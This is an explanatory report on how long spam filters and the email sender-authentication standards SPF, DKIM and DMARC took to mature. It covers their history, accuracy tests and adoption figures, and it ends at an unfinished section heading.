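# How long defenses against spam and phishing took to mature, and what that implies for AI-enabled fraud

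## What are spam and phishing, and when is a defense against them mature?

Spam is unsolicited messaging sent in bulk, whether or not the sender means to cheat anyone. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access. Both became mass problems in the mid-1990s, and mail providers, standards bodies, police forces and legislatures have worked against them ever since. Some of their defenses became good within about a decade, while others are still only partly deployed. Criminals now use AI to write fraudulent messages, clone voices and fake video, and the defenses against those methods are new. The history of email defenses gives some idea of how long such defenses take to mature and what delays them.

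### How an email travels

Much of the trouble starts with how email travels. The sender's program usually hands the message to the sender's mail server, which forwards it to the recipient's mail server, and the recipient fetches it from there (Debatty, 2020, *Email (in)security*). Mail servers communicate through the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which Postel specified in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (1982), when the internet linked only a few institutions.

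An SMTP transaction has three steps. The sending machine gives a MAIL command with the sender's address, then a RCPT command for each recipient, and finally a DATA command followed by the message itself. In Postel's worked example, Smith at a host called Alpha writes to Jones, Green and Brown at a host called Beta. Beta accepts Smith's address, accepts Jones and Brown as recipients, and rejects Green because it has no such user. Beta checks the recipients against its own mailboxes, but it has no list in which to look up Smith, and the protocol does not require it to verify him. The sender's address is mainly used for returning error reports. If Alpha had given somebody else's address, Beta could have accepted it in the same way.

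The "From" line that the recipient reads is part of the message text, like a letterhead inside an envelope, and SMTP does not require it to match the address in the MAIL command. Klensin (2008), who edited a later version of the standard, warned that "even fairly casual users" could connect directly to a mail server and create messages that would fool a naive recipient.

This design was reasonable in 1982. O'Reilly's *SMTP Security Issues* attributes the missing security to an internet whose operators mostly knew and trusted one another. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* adds that connections were slow and unreliable, so the pressing problem was getting mail through at all. A quarter of a century later, when spam was everywhere, Klensin still opposed making it harder for users to put other addresses in these fields. For example, an assistant may send mail on a manager's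 behalf, and a company may want error reports to go to a special mailbox. Any check on senders would break these uses unless it made room for them.

### Spam, phishing and business email compromise

*Spam and phishing in 2025*, an annual review by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes an ordinary piece of spam. During a world tour by the pop group BLACKPINK, spammers advertised a "luggage scooter" that they claimed was the motorized suitcase the band used. The message was spam simply because it went to huge numbers of people who had not asked for it.

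*Early Phishing* (Rekouche, 2011) reproduces the kind of phishing message that teenage hackers sent in 1994 to new subscribers of America Online (AOL), then a large American online service. The sender poses as customer service, mentions a problem with the records, and writes, "we need you to reply to this message with your current password". The sender then warns that subscribers who refuse will be disconnected.

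Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses by email as an executive, employee or supplier to redirect a payment. In one case that Kaspersky describes, an employee received a fake forwarded conversation between the sender and a colleague, which ended with an out-of-office reply or a request to hand the task to someone else. The criminal pressed the employee to pay urgently for a license, and attached wire instructions and a forged bank letter.

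These categories overlap, since a phishing message that goes to a million people is also spam. A BEC message may go to one person, contain no malicious link and resemble ordinary office mail, so a filter that looks for bulk has little to detect. The supposed sender also affects whether phishing succeeds. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) reports a 2006 study at Indiana University in which phishing emails obtained credentials 16% of the time when they came from an unknown sender and 72% of the time when they appeared to come from a friend.

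Spam is harder to define than it looks, and every percentage reported for it depends on thousands of judgments about which messages count. Brunton's history *Spam* describes how two researchers, Cormack and Lynam, defined it as unsolicited, unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. They applied this definition to the internal email of Enron, the failed energy company, which a US regulator had made public. Stock tips, sports betting pools and bulk religious mail all looked like spam to them, but they later suspected that much of it was not, because Enron's staff really did write to one another about such things.

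### When the problem began

The earliest known case of spam dates from early May 1978, well before spam became a problem. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted an audience for two product presentations in California. ARPANET, the US defense research network that preceded the internet, had a printed directory of its users. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* recounts how Thuerk and an engineer, Carl Gartley, set out to email everyone listed on the West Coast. Their mail program accepted only 320 addresses and the rest spilled into the body of the message, so they sent it again to the people it had missed. CJR's *And that's the way it was* (2013) puts the number of recipients at 393, and Ferrara puts it at over 400.

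The Defense Communications Agency, which ran ARPANET, called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rule that reserved the network for government business, and complained to Thuerk's boss. Templeton thinks this reaction probably kept the problem away for many years. That is plausible, but it depended on a single operator that could pressure an offender's employer, and the internet that followed had no such operator.

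By 1994, scolding senders no longer stopped spam. In January, someone posted a religious message to every group on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. The Internet Society (2017), a nonprofit that supports internet standards, lists it as the first large-scale spam on Usenet. In April, two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in more than 6,000 groups at once. Ferrara notes that their firm went out of business and that Canter lost his license to practice law. Others copied the method anyway, and in 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission held hearings on spam.

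Phishing took shape in the same months, inside AOL. According to Rekouche, who was 16 at the time, a fellow hacker showed him in the summer of 1994 how to pose as an AOL employee in the chat rooms where the service placed its newest members. Doing this by hand was slow, and AOL's staff usually closed the offending account within five minutes. In January 1995 Rekouche released AOHell, a program that sent the phishing messages automatically. The word "phishing" first appeared in its windows and documentation. With the program, one person could reach 200 to 300 people before AOL cut the connection. Rekouche counts thousands of attacks in 1995, and dozens of imitation programs by that September. His totals are rough because he was recalling these events sixteen years later. He also writes that organized criminals took over phishing from the early 2000s and turned from AOL passwords to bank accounts.

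### How much email was spam

The share of spam in email rose steeply after 2001, peaked around 2008 and has since fallen to a little under half. These figures come from different sources that used different methods. The anti-spam law that the US Congress passed in 2003 includes an estimate that unsolicited commercial email had grown from 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half, but it gives no source for either figure. The share also varied widely between mailboxes. Brunton cites an early research paper on filtering in which one user judged 45 of 222 incoming messages, about 20%, to be junk.

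Evidence from around the peak is even less precise. Klensin wrote in October 2008 that many mail operators found that unwanted bulk mail "vastly exceeds" the wanted kind. Brunton estimated in 2013 that spam's share of email before filtering had tripled or quadrupled from the 20% in that early sample, which implies 60 to 80%. The Computer History Museum's undated page *What Happened on May 3rd* gives a figure as high as 90%. It seems safe to say that well over half of all email was spam in those years, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

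Recent figures are better, though they come from one company. Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99% of email worldwide in 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024. The share was higher late in the year, averaging 49.26% in the last quarter and reaching 52.87% in November. These numbers come from Kaspersky's own telemetry and count scams, phishing and malicious attachments as spam along with advertising. Statista's *Spam share of global email traffic 2011-2023* (2024) describes the company's long-run series as covering the spam that Kaspersky's laboratory and products encountered and filtered. That is a large sample of the mail sent to one vendor's customers, and other vendors would get somewhat different figures.

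All these shares are for mail in transit. The share of spam in a person's inbox is much smaller because filters remove most of it before it gets there.

### What "mature" can mean

No defense has ended spam or phishing, so ending them can't be the test of a mature defense. Nearly half of all email is still spam. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, records 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, compared with 3.76 million in 2024. That count may miss many attacks, because some mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing messages to the group.

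Princeton CITP's *30th Anniversary of First Spam Email; No End in Sight* (2008) explains why spam was never likely to end. If anyone can write to anyone and sending costs almost nothing, people will send a great many messages, and identifying the unwanted ones often requires reading them. On this view, it is surprising how well people have coped. A defense is mature, then, when it holds down losses and nuisance without taking more money or effort than people will tolerate. Someone who glances at a junk folder once a week has a mature defense against spam, but may have a poor one against a forged invoice, because nuisance can fall without losses falling too.

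### One-sided and two-sided defenses

Suppose burglars start entering houses by posing as gas-meter readers. A householder who fits a door chain is safer right away, whatever the neighbors or the gas company do. The chain is a one-sided defense because it protects its users as soon as one party deploys it. The gas company could instead give its readers identity badges, but these help only if householders ask to see them, and a householder who insists on a badge before the company has issued any will turn away the real meter reader. Badges are a two-sided defense, and each side has a reason to wait for the other.

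A mail provider can install a spam filter on its own, and its customers benefit at once. Sender authentication checks that a message really comes from the domain it names, using the standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. It requires domain owners to publish authentication information and receiving servers to check it.

A party that could deploy a defense alone may still choose not to pay for it. AOL's phishers used accounts they had stolen or opened with fake billing details. Rekouche points out that smaller online services already verified billing automatically. AOL could have done the same without anyone else's cooperation. Kathy Ryan, an AOL vice president, said publicly that the company had accepted throwaway accounts as a business decision because its aggressive distribution of sign-up software was worth more. Subscribers whose accounts the phishers stole bore the cost through unexpected bills,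 at $3.50 for each hour online.

### Counting the years

Dating each defense by the same five milestones makes it easier to compare defenses as different as a spam filter and a signed phone call. The table applies the milestones to the meter-reader badges, using invented years.

| Milestone | Condition | Badges | Years after the harm began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | Criminals use the method routinely against many victims | 2000 | 0 |
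| First working defense | At least one party uses something that works outside a trial | 2002 | 2 |
| Common standard | The parties publish one agreed specification | 2005 | 5 |
| Half coverage | The defense covers half of the cases it is meant for | 2011 | 11 |
| Enforced coverage | Whatever fails the check is routinely refused | 2016 | 16 |

In this invented case, the gas company had a working badge after two years, but burglars could keep posing as meter readers for another fourteen. A report that gave only the date of the invention would make the defense look quick, while the last date alone would not show that most of the time passed between the agreed standard and general use.

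The number of years a defense took to mature depends on a few choices. The count could start with the first known incident or with large-scale harm. For email, these are sixteen years apart, in 1978 and 1994, and the later date is fairer because almost nobody had a reason to build a defense before then. For phishing, the count starts in January 1995, with AOHell. "Half" can mean half of companies or half of traffic, and a few very large mail providers can bring half of traffic under a defense years before half of companies adopt it. The milestones may also arrive out of order. Automatic billing checks, for example, were in use elsewhere before phishing began on AOL.

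SPF, a defense that lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, illustrates the method. Its specification came out in April 2006, so the common standard came twelve years after the Usenet advertisement and eleven after AOHell.

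## How did spam filters come to work, and how long did it take?

Spam filters became dependable between 2002 and 2005, eight to eleven years after Canter and Siegel's Usenet advertisement. Early filters checked only which machine had sent a message, while the ones that worked compared the message's text with mail that people had already sorted into spam and legitimate mail.

### Blocklists and hand-written rules

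In September 1997 the network engineer Paul Vixie was offering other operators a feed that made their routers discard all traffic from networks that sent spam. Bush (1997), in *BGP blackholing spam*, urged them to look at it, but could not guess how much work maintaining the list would take. Discarding all traffic was harsher than necessary, since refusing mail was enough. On October 3 Vixie's colleague Eric Ziegast copied the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, and wrote four lines of configuration that made a mail server check each sender against it. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, dates the first DNS blocklist to that day.

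The list was a one-sided defense, but it blocked all mail from a listed machine, whatever the message, so it also stopped legitimate mail. In June 1998 it blocked a mail server of Microsoft's MSN service for three and a half days, and MSN customers lost mail because of spam that other people had relayed through the company's machines. It had blocked Microsoft once before, and Vixie (1998), in *RBL Update*, wrote that the company had moved its servers to new addresses, presumably in the hope that he would not notice.

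Early filters that examined the message used rules. SpamAssassin, a free program released in 2001, gives a message points for each suspicious feature and treats it as spam if the total is high enough. The programmer Paul Graham spent six months writing his own rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reports that just looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and each stricter rule lost more good messages. He also complained that nobody, including the developer, knew what a score meant or how many points a message should get for containing the word "sex".

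### Statistical filters

A statistical filter avoids that question by counting. It records how often each word occurs in mail that the user has marked as spam and in mail the user has kept, and then applies Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(spam | words) = S / (S + G)

S = P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) × …

G = P(good) × P(word 1 | good) × P(word 2 | good) × …

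Here P(word 1 | spam) is the share of past spam that contains the first word. Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones, and a new message offers "free meeting templates, click here". The invented counts for its three most telling words are:

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Good messages containing it | Odds that it signals spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| click | 400 | 20 | 20 to 1 |
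| free | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 |
| meeting | 5 | 100 | 1 to 20 |

If spam and good mail are equally likely beforehand, S is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0003, and G is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00003. The probability of spam is 0.0003 / 0.00033, or about 91%. Graham's filter treated anything above 90% as spam, so this message would go to the junk folder.

The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the words' probabilities as if the words occurred independently. But "click" and "free" often occur together in spam, so the second word adds less evidence than the formula assumes. This makes the filter overconfident, which does little harm as long as most messages fall on the correct side of the threshold.

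Graham thought that for most users losing a real message is ten times worse than receiving spam, so he doubled every count from the good pile. In the example, this raises G to 0.00024 and lowers the probability to 56%, so the message reaches the inbox. He also used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50%, and counted words in the headers and formatting code as well as the text. The code for bright red was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The word "Lisp", a programming language that Graham's correspondents often mentioned, was almost enough on its own to get a message through the filter.

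After learning from about 4,000 messages of each kind, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported a later month in which 4 of about 1,750 spams got through. By then the filter had wrongly blocked 5 of about 7,740 good messages, or 0.06%, though Graham did not trust this rate because the sample was small. All of these results come from one man's mailbox.

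Two research groups had presented statistical spam filters at the same conference four years earlier, in 1998. The better filter, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, caught 92% of spam but lost 1.16% of good mail. Someone who receives 50 good messages a day would lose one every other day with that filter, compared with about one a month with Graham's. Graham blamed the difference mostly on Pantel and Lin's filter ignoring message headers, and partly on its being trained on only 160 spams and 466 other messages.

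Test mail was also scarce because email is private. Brunton describes how Jason Rennie, who released an early mail-sorting program in 1996, could find only four people willing to have it tested on their mail, including himself. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had only invented a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. The delay happened because researchers had too little data and nobody had yet built a version that others would want to copy, not because anyone had to be brought to agree.

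### Independent tests

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, tested spam filters from 2005 to 2007. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the first year's trial covered 53 filters and 318,482 messages. Each filter received the messages one at a time in date order, labeled each as spam or good, and gave it a score. It then received the correct answer, as if a user had corrected every mistake immediately.

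The public test set mixed 39,399 good messages from Enron with 52,790 spam messages from 2005, whose headers the organizers altered to make them look like mail to Enron. The participating groups ran their own filters on this set, and three people tested the filters on their own mail, which stayed private. These are some results on the public set, from Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*:

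| Filter | Good mail lost | Spam missed | Spam missed if the filter may lose 1 good message in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, as installed | 0.06% | 39.51% | 31.31% |
| SpamAssassin, statistical part only | 0.25% | 1.29% | 2.56% |
| Bogofilter (statistical, free) | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.41% |
| Andrej Bratko's compression filter | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.78% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because any filter can miss less spam by losing more good mail. Bratko's filter used data compression models, which work on sequences of characters instead of whole words. The gap between the two SpamAssassin rows suggests how much learning from the user's own mail added to hand-written rules, but it exaggerates the benefit because the test did not allow network access, so SpamAssassin could not consult blocklists.

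Results on private mail varied more. Bratko's filter missed 11.74% of one user's spam, with only 775 spam messages to learn from. Cormack and Lynam concluded that filters were "quite effective, but not a panacea", and that the results cast doubt on many public claims both for and against the effectiveness of filters.

Real users don't correct every mistake at once, so in 2006 the organizers added a harder test in which filters learned whether a message was spam only after some 500 to 1,000 more messages. They measured error as the chance that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random good one. With this delay, the best filter's error on the English public set roughly tripled, from 0.054% to 0.167%, but was still low. Cormack also collected new mail from one of the 2005 volunteers, whose spam had grown by about half, and cut the sample to match the size and mix of the 2005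 one. The best error on that person's mail fell from 0.045% to 0.036%. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) concluded that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters".

### Learning from everyone's reports

Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Large mail providers adopted the idea and pooled their customers' reports. Each spam report gives the provider a labeled example. When a provider has millions of customers, the first few hundred reports of a campaign can let it block the copies still arriving, and a new customer gets a trained filter on the first day.

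In a large pool, careless users' errors also matter less. One TREC volunteer reported his filter's mistakes for eight months, and his records still listed 421 of about 40,000 spam messages as good. In 2007 the TREC organizers tested filters when some users never reported anything, and ran a separate test in which filters could request the correct label for only a small number of messages. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2007), David Sculley and Gabriel Wachman of Tufts University came close to the accuracy of full labeling with a small fraction of the labels.

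Graham distrusted shared filters because a spammer can test a message against a copy until it gets through. One company already ran its clients' mail through SpamAssassin to tell them whether it would be caught. The big providers responded by keeping their filters secret. Ferrara gives this secrecy as one reason so little is known about how good filters now work.

It also makes their accuracy hard to check. Ferrara describes it as nearly perfect, and notes that the network company Cisco advertises catching over 99.9% of spam while losing fewer than one good message in a million. Google likewise says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If so, these filters miss less than a tenth of the share that Bratko's missed in 2005. But these are the companies' own figures, and they may leave out spam that neither the filter nor the user recognizes. Customers' willingness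 to rely on these filters is good evidence that they work well, though it can't confirm the exact figures.

### How spammers responded

Spammers first tried misspelling words, which defeats a rule that looks for an exact word but backfires against a statistical filter. An obscene word with a zero in place of the letter "o" almost never occurs in legitimate mail, so once a filter has seen it a few times, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

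Padding spam with ordinary text is a more serious attack, and it can also poison the training data. Suppose the user in the earlier example reports another 1,000 spams, 100 of which contain the word "meeting" as padding. The word is now in 105 of 2,000 spam messages, or about 5%, compared with 10% of good ones. It was 20 times as common in good mail as in spam, and is now only about twice as common, so genuine mail about meetings is more likely to go to junk. Graham's limit of fifteen words makes padding less useful, since most ordinary words are too close to neutral to be among the fifteen. A spammer also can't easily guess which words are unusual in a particular person's mail.

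Other spammers put their sales pitch in a picture, which left filters few words to count. Researchers responded with software that looked for spam in the images, some of it using neural networks. Filters could also still read the links in a message, and Graham's already examined the web addresses in link and image tags.

Blocklists faced a different problem, because spammers kept changing where they sent from. Clayton's 2004 talk, *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, listed their methods in order: disposable dial-up accounts, mail servers that relayed for anyone, badly configured proxies on home broadband, trojans (malicious programs that gave spammers control of other people's computers), and finally guessing passwords by brute force. A paper with almost the same title, *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004), reports that one virus, MyDoom, infected one in 85 customers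 of a large British internet provider. Blocklist operators kept up by listing such machines in bulk. One operator, SORBS, listed 1.2 million open web proxies and 1.4 million of another type on a typical day in June 2004.

Receivers could also treat unfamiliar machines as suspect. According to CircleID, a site on internet infrastructure, the researchers Camp and Liu observed that most machines on the internet send no mail, and that a machine that suddenly starts is over 95% likely to be sending spam. None of these measures removed the hijacked machines, but filters could still scan the messages they sent.

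### Why postage failed

Spammers kept going even as filters improved, because sending costs so little that it can pay even if filters catch nearly every copy. Graham had expected good enough filters to make spam unprofitable and spammers to give up. Another approach was to make each message take computing work to send. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each message, which would barely affect someone writing to a friend but would be a heavy burden for someone writing to millions. In Adam Back's version, hashcash, the sender's computer tries numbers until it finds one that, combined with the recipient's address and the date, produces a scrambled code starting with enough zeros. This search is slow, but the recipient's machine can check the result almost instantly.

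Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first treated the spammer as a business:

- A PC with electricity and a connection costs about $1 a day, and the spammer wants another $1 a day in profit from each machine.
- Spammers had once charged up to 0.1 cents per message and might do so again, so 2,000 messages would earn the $2.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so a limit of 2,000 messages a day requires a puzzle that takes 43 seconds.

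They then assumed that spammers would use a million hijacked computers and pay nothing for them. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day in 2004. Limiting spam to 1% of that number would allow 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 per hijacked computer, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds to solve.

The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day that needed a puzzle, but usage varied enough that both limits would have held up some legitimate senders. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of the British provider, allowing for the many people who turn on their computers just before they write. They found that the puzzles would have held up 5% of legitimate senders under the looser limit and 13% under the stricter one. They concluded that the gap between good and bad senders would have to be many orders of magnitude wider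 for puzzles to work. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. Camp and Liu tried to fix it by taking each machine's past behavior into account, but a receiver with a reliable record of that behavior can already filter on it without a puzzle.

### Counting the years

| Date | Defense | Years after April 1994 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | DNS blocklist | 3 | No comparable figure |
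| 1998 | Pantel and Lin's statistical filter | 4 | 92% of spam caught, 1.16% of good mail lost |
| 2001 | SpamAssassin | 7 | About 60% caught, 0.06% lost (in 2005, without network access) |
| August 2002 | Graham's filter | 8 | Over 99.5% caught, none of about 4,000 lost (his own mail) |
| November 2005 | Best filter at TREC | 11 | 98.2% caught, 0.1% lost |

Measured against the five milestones, the first working defense came after three years, and filters never needed a common standard. Half coverage is hard to date because providers turned filters on for their customers and nobody kept count, but the mid-2000s is a reasonable guess. Enforced coverage came at the same time, since moving a message to the junk folder is itself enforcement.

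Filters matured quickly because a provider could install one and retrain it against new tricks without anyone else's cooperation. A puzzle scheme would have needed new software on both the sending and receiving sides. The first receiver to require puzzles would have rejected nearly all its real mail, and the first sender to solve them would have gained nothing. Laurie and Clayton's figures suggest that puzzles would have failed even if everyone had adopted them, so their failure is not clear evidence that coordination was the obstacle. Coordination did affect how hashcash, one such scheme, was used. Its inventor, Adam Back, wrote in 2004 that "because of network effect concerns" he was using it only to help good mail get past filters, and did not require it.

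## How does a mail server check who sent a message, and how far has the check spread?

A spam filter has little evidence of fraud when a criminal copies a bank's usual email word for word. Sender authentication checks the domain instead of the text. It works well against forged domains when both the sender and the receiver use its three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. About 62% of the million most popular domains now publish an SPF record, but only about 21% have a DMARC policy stating that receivers should quarantine or reject forged mail.

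### One forged email, three checks

Suppose a criminal emails a bank's customer asking for her password and writes "security@mybank.example" in the From line. The bank has set up all three standards, and the customer's mail provider checks them.

For SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the bank publishes its list of permitted servers in the DNS as a line of text, such as "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all". The middle part is a permitted address, and "-all" means every other address fails. When the criminal's server connects, the receiving server takes the domain from the MAIL command, fetches that domain's list and looks for the connecting server's IP address. If the criminal gave the bank's domain, the address isn't on the list and the check fails.

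The criminal can avoid this by giving their own domain, crook.example, and publishing an SPF list for it that includes their server. The check then passes, but the customer sees only the From line, which SPF does not cover.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's mail server digitally signs each outgoing message with a private key and names the bank's domain in the signature. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and uses it to check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since. The criminal doesn't have the bank's key, but can leave the message unsigned, as many honest senders do, or sign it correctly as crook.example.

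DMARC closes this gap by tying both checks to the From line. Under the current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The match can be "strict", where the two domains are identical, or "relaxed", where they belong to the same organization, as news.mybank.example and mybank.example do. In this case both checks succeeded for crook.example, which does not match, so the message fails.

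In its DMARC record, the bank also states how it would like receivers to treat messages that fail. The policy can be "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject". Enforcement means using either of the last two. The bank can also list an address where receivers can send daily reports on the mail they have seen under its name. With these reports, the bank can find forgotten systems that send real mail without authentication, and fix them before it starts enforcing.

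| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mail from the bank | Pass for mybank.example | Pass for mybank.example | Pass |
| Forgery with the bank's domain in the MAIL command | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery with the criminal's domain in the MAIL command | Pass for crook.example | Pass for crook.example | Fail, because neither domain matches |
| Real mail that a university forwards to a former student | Fail | Pass for mybank.example | Pass |
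| Fraud from mybank-help.example, which the criminal owns | Pass for mybank-help.example | Pass for mybank-help.example | Pass |

### What the checks miss

The last row shows the simplest way around DMARC. A criminal who registers a lookalike domain can set up all three standards for it, and every check will pass. The criminal can also use "MyBank Security" as the display name on an unrelated address. Herr and Levine say that both tricks fall outside DMARC's scope.

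Messages from hijacked accounts also pass the checks, which cover only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign. If a criminal steals an employee's password and writes from the employee's real account, the company's own server sends and signs the message. This is a serious gap in the defense against business email compromise.

An SPF list that is too broad can also let forgeries through. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) examined the records of about 12 million domains. Around a third permitted fewer than 20 addresses, but 34.7% permitted more than 100,000, mostly because their owners had included all the addresses of a large hosting or email company. Anyone who can send from one of those addresses can put the domain in both the MAIL command and the From line and pass SPF. The message then passes DMARC too, because the two domains match and DMARC requires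 only one successful check.

Real mail can also fail the check when it is forwarded. When a university forwards the bank's message to a former student, the university's server is not on the bank's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually survives, which is why Herr and Levine tell domains with a "reject" policy not to rely on SPF alone. Mailing lists are harder because many add a footer or change the subject line, which breaks the signature. If a subscriber whose employer has a "reject" policy posts to such a list, other subscribers' providers may refuse the message, and the list software may treat the refusals as signs of dead addresses and unsubscribe those people.

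Mailing lists have dealt with this by replacing the author's address in the From line with one of their own. Herr and Levine also say that receivers must not refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy, and should weigh other evidence such as the domain's usual sending patterns. They concede that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail and that this advice is unlikely to change that.

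### From first draft to standard

| Standard | First draft | First published specification | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 2003 | April 2006, as an experiment | 2014, as a proposed standard |
| DKIM | 2006 | 2007, as a proposed standard | |
| DMARC | 2012 | 2015, for information only | May 2026, as a proposed standard |

The draft dates come from *The Evolution of Email Authentication*, a timeline by dmarcian, a company that sells DMARC services. Even the earliest draft came eight years after AOHell. According to the timeline, PayPal and Yahoo were privately using a version of the same idea well before DMARC existed. They began working together in 2006 and by 2007 were blocking mail based on SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM.

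The 2026 revision of DMARC took about seven years. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), serious work began soon after the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, finished a related protocol in 2019. The revision changes how receivers work out which organization a domain belongs to. It also lets a bank set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, such as an invented refunds.mybank.example, and drops a setting that applied the policy to only a percentage of failing mail. According to EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis* (2026), most existing records should keep working unchanged.

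### How many domains take part

SPF and DMARC records are public, so researchers can count them by querying the DNS for every domain on a list. DKIM is harder to count because the location of a domain's key depends on a label that appears only in its signed messages. These are the results for the million most popular domains:

| Date of scan or study | Publish SPF | Publish DMARC | Enforce DMARC |
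|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.7% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| 2015 | 42.2% | 1.0% | Not reported |
| October 2017 | 49.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 11.9% | Not reported |
| May 2023 | 60.2% | 22.6% | Not reported |
| July 2026 | 61.8% | 45.8% | 21.5% |

Czybik and colleagues collected the figures for 2014, 2015 and 2022 from earlier studies and ran the 2023 scan themselves. The 2017 row is from Hu and Wang (2018), *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*. The last row is calculated from counts in Berezin (2026), *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, which found SPF on about 618,000 domains and DMARC on 458,467, of which 46.9% enforce it. The ranking changed from Alexa's to Tranco's between 2022 and 2023, so small differences around then mean little.

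SPF reached half of these domains around 2020, about 14 years after its specification and 25 years after AOHell. Its use has barely grown since 2023, probably in part because many of the remaining domains handle no mail. Only about 659,000 of the million name a server that receives email. Domains that handle no mail still benefit from an SPF record, because a criminal can forge any domain. In the scan of 12 million domains, more than 200,000 without a mail server published an SPF record that permits no senders.

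DMARC publication doubled between 2023 and 2026. Berezin attributes much of the growth to Google and Yahoo, which in 2024 began requiring a DMARC record from bulk senders but accepted a policy of "none". As a result, more than half of the domains that publish DMARC don't enforce it. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and "none", and another 32,682 domains have the same record without its final semicolon. Together, these domains make up a fifth of all publishers, and their owners don't receive reports. The share of publishers that enforce DMARC fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July scan.

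Some published records also contain errors, including 2.9% of SPF records in 2023. The hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14 DNS lookups, more than the limit of ten, and the error affected 68,347 domains. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about their mistakes, and two weeks later about 3.3% of the faulty records had been corrected.

Mailbox providers adopted DMARC much faster than domain owners did, because a few companies run most consumer mailboxes. By dmarcian's estimate, providers that held about 60% of the world's consumer inboxes were using DMARC in 2012, the year of its first draft. DMARC therefore covered half of consumer inboxes at least fourteen years before it covered half of domains.

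### Why the 2026 figures disagree

| Scan in 2026 | Domains | Publish DMARC | Enforce, among publishers | Enforce, among all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard, August | 99,300 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37.2% |
| Berezin, July | 1 million | 45.8% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
| EasyDMARC, March | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 43.9% | 22.9% |
| French maritime study, March | 129 | 71% | 56% | 40% |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different domains. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) covers only the top of the popularity ranking, where large organizations with security staff are common. EasyDMARC (2026) found that 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, publish DMARC and over 80% enforce it. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) covers 129 organizations in a single industry. Czybik and colleagues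 cite a much broader 2020 study of 168 million domains, 25% of which had SPF. Another study that year found SPF on 50.7% of 2 million popular domains.

EasyDMARC's main figure doesn't fit this pattern. A larger share of its domains publish DMARC than of Berezin's, even though its list is nearly twice as long and should include more small and neglected domains. EasyDMARC counted 937,931 domains that publish DMARC, of which 411,935 enforce it. The company presumably built its list differently, for example by leaving out inactive domains.

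EasyDMARC and Chenard's company, Palisade, both work in email authentication and gain customers when people worry about unprotected domains. Berezin's figures are the best guide to the trend. Berezin works for a marketing firm, but the data come from OpenINTEL, a measurement project run by the University of Twente and two Dutch internet organizations, and follow the same kind of list for years. But all these counts treat a large bank and an abandoned hobby site as one domain each, so they don't show what share of email DMARC protects.

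### Does forged mail reach the inbox?

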